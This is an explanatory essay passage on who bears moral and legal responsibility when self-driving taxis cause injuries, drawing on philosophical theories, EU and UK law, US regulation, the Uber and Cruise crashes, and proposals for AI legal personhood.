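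One objection is that people can decline to take responsibility, and those with the most to explain have the most reason to decline. Regulators could make accepting responsibility a condition of certain jobs, so that anyone running a taxi company would have to agree to answer for its crashes. That seems sensible, although taking responsibility would then be much less like a gift to the victim, because the executive would have to do it.

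Another objection is that the pedestrian's need for an explanation may already oblige the company to give her one. A defender could reply that a general duty to help people doesn't give the pedestrian a particular person to question or a right she can waive. But Kiener's two proposals are also in some tension, because if everyone who contributed to the crash is already answerable for it, the chief engineer has little responsibility left to take. Taking responsibility would then be most useful as a way to give the pedestrian one person who has to reply.

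### A reason to leave the rule unwritten

Danks and Kirby's theory could give developers a reason to make their taxis less safe, because it makes them responsible for the rules they write but not for what a learned network does unexpectedly. The invented rule that made the taxi slow down near unfamiliar markings prevented four of the five expected injuries. If the remaining injury happens because the rule has a flaw, the developer is responsible for it. Without the rule, all five injuries would happen but the taxi would be responsible for them, so a developer who wants to avoid blame has a reason to leave the rule out. Porter and colleagues warn more generally that people and institutions could escape their own responsibility by talking about transferring it to AI.

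Like Véliz's worry about reckless developers, this objection doesn't show that the taxi is blameless, but it does call for another way to keep developers careful. Danks and Kirby leave room for one, since they treat the company's liability as a further question. A legislature could make the developer pay for every injury, whether or not the taxi is morally responsible. At $2 million per injury, the developer would pay $10 million without the rule and $2 million with it. The developer would then save money by including the rule if slower trips cost it less than $8 million.

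If the taxi were morally responsible, the developer would not have to be any less responsible. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not "to be cut up, like a pie".

These replies answer most of the objection, but moral blame and liability are not completely separate in practice. Prosecutors, juries and customers all care who was at fault. A company that persuaded them that its taxi had "decided" to drive on might escape a criminal charge or keep its reputation, even if it still had to pay the hospital bills.

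### Liability for a product that learns

Claims for compensation fall under tort law. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) says tort law works most smoothly when responsibility can be traced directly to particular people or companies. In a negligence claim, the injured person usually has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, which can be difficult if no one foresaw what the taxi would do. Product liability mostly avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether the product was defective.

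The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985, which still covers older products. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Under the directive, courts judging whether a product is defective must consider any ability it has to keep learning after its release. Its preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This is close to the opposite of Danks and Kirby's rule. If a taxi learned harmful behaviour from its own trips, that could be a reason to find the taxi defective and make its manufacturer pay.

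Manufacturers have a defence if they can show that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product came onto the market or while it was still under their control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the particular company knew. A developer who had never thought about murals could not use this defence if a simulation would have revealed the problem. A company that keeps updating its taxis keeps them under its control, so it may lose the defence if a defect becomes discoverable after they come onto the market. EU countries may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can show that the public interest requires it.

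Proving that a neural network is defective could be very expensive. The directive therefore allows courts to order a company to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The pedestrian still has to show some connection between the product and her injury, and a company could argue that even a very safe taxi would have hit her.

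### Who stands in for the driver

Traffic laws assume that a car has a driver, so governments have had to decide who or what takes the driver's place. In February 2016, NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator, told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver" of a proposed car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA was interpreting equipment standards, such as those requiring certain controls and displays to be within the driver's reach or view. If nobody in the car drives, it makes little sense to place a warning light where an occupant can see it. Some newspapers reported the decision as if the software had acquired a new legal status, but NHTSA did not address whether the software could be to blame for a crash.

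Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how it drives. A vehicle that travels without anyone in charge must also have a licensed operator. A taxi passenger has neither role. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. If a vehicle breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine the company or order it to put things right. The company commits a crime if it hides or falsifies important safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

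An earlier British law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to wait while experts argue about the network's role. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no human driver. Since July 2026, state law has allowed officers to issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" without knowing whether anyone there foresaw the violation. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the company has to report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend its permit.

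### Who paid after Uber and Cruise

Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) points out that the people who made the decisions about the car's perception and safety systems were not held liable either.

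Vasquez had little chance of preventing the crash once the danger was close. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), she also believed that an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it. She says Uber told her to monitor its Slack messages continuously, while Uber says she was supposed to do this only when she wasn't driving. None of this fully excuses her, since a driver watching the road could have reacted before the alert. But other people had decided how much depended on her attention. A whistleblower quoted in the same paper said Uber was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility."

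*What's my role?* (2024) offers a way to reveal such decisions. It maps each task to the people or systems that were supposed to carry it out, then marks how the task fell short. In the Uber case, "warning of collision" becomes "late warning of collision". The map shows the driving software as a cause without moral agency, so investigators have to go on to examine the people who designed the warning and those who relied on it.

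Cruise, whose taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, did face penalties as a company:

| Authority | Penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits | Unsafe vehicles and misleading information about the crash |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Incomplete account of the crash |
| NHTSA, 2024 | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
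| US Justice Department, 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | False report to federal investigators |

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, all for what its staff told the authorities and none for the software's error in pulling over. That makes sense if fines are for wrongdoing, because people control whether they leave the dragging out of a report. Cruise also reached a settlement with the pedestrian, which the press put at between $8 million and $12 million. It therefore paid far more in compensation than in fines, and no court had to find that anyone at Cruise should have foreseen the crash.

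### Making the taxi a legal person

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots themselves responsible for compensating for damage they cause. The following year, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and would let manufacturers escape their responsibilities. The Commission did not pursue the proposal, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

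Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, revive the idea in a more flexible form. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so a machine could have some duties without having a vote or being conscious. Their best precedent is the ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay for the harm it has done, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. They argue that courts might one day need to treat an AI system the same way if it keeps running after its owner dies.

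Another precedent is the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version, in which AI systems have registered capital or insurance. Under such a cap, if a taxi had $500,000 and caused a pedestrian an injury costing $2 million, the pedestrian would be $1.5 million short, and the company could keep the profits from its other taxis. Lawmakers could solve this by requiring more insurance or making the company pay the rest, but neither solution requires making the taxi a person.

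Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks responsibility could extend to AI agents when it becomes impractical to trace a decision to any human. Parts of such an agent may come from several companies, none of which directly determines what it does. But Burgess still assigns ultimate responsibility for an agent to its owner, and a taxi's owner is usually easy to find because the company needs a permit to operate and often puts its name on the car.
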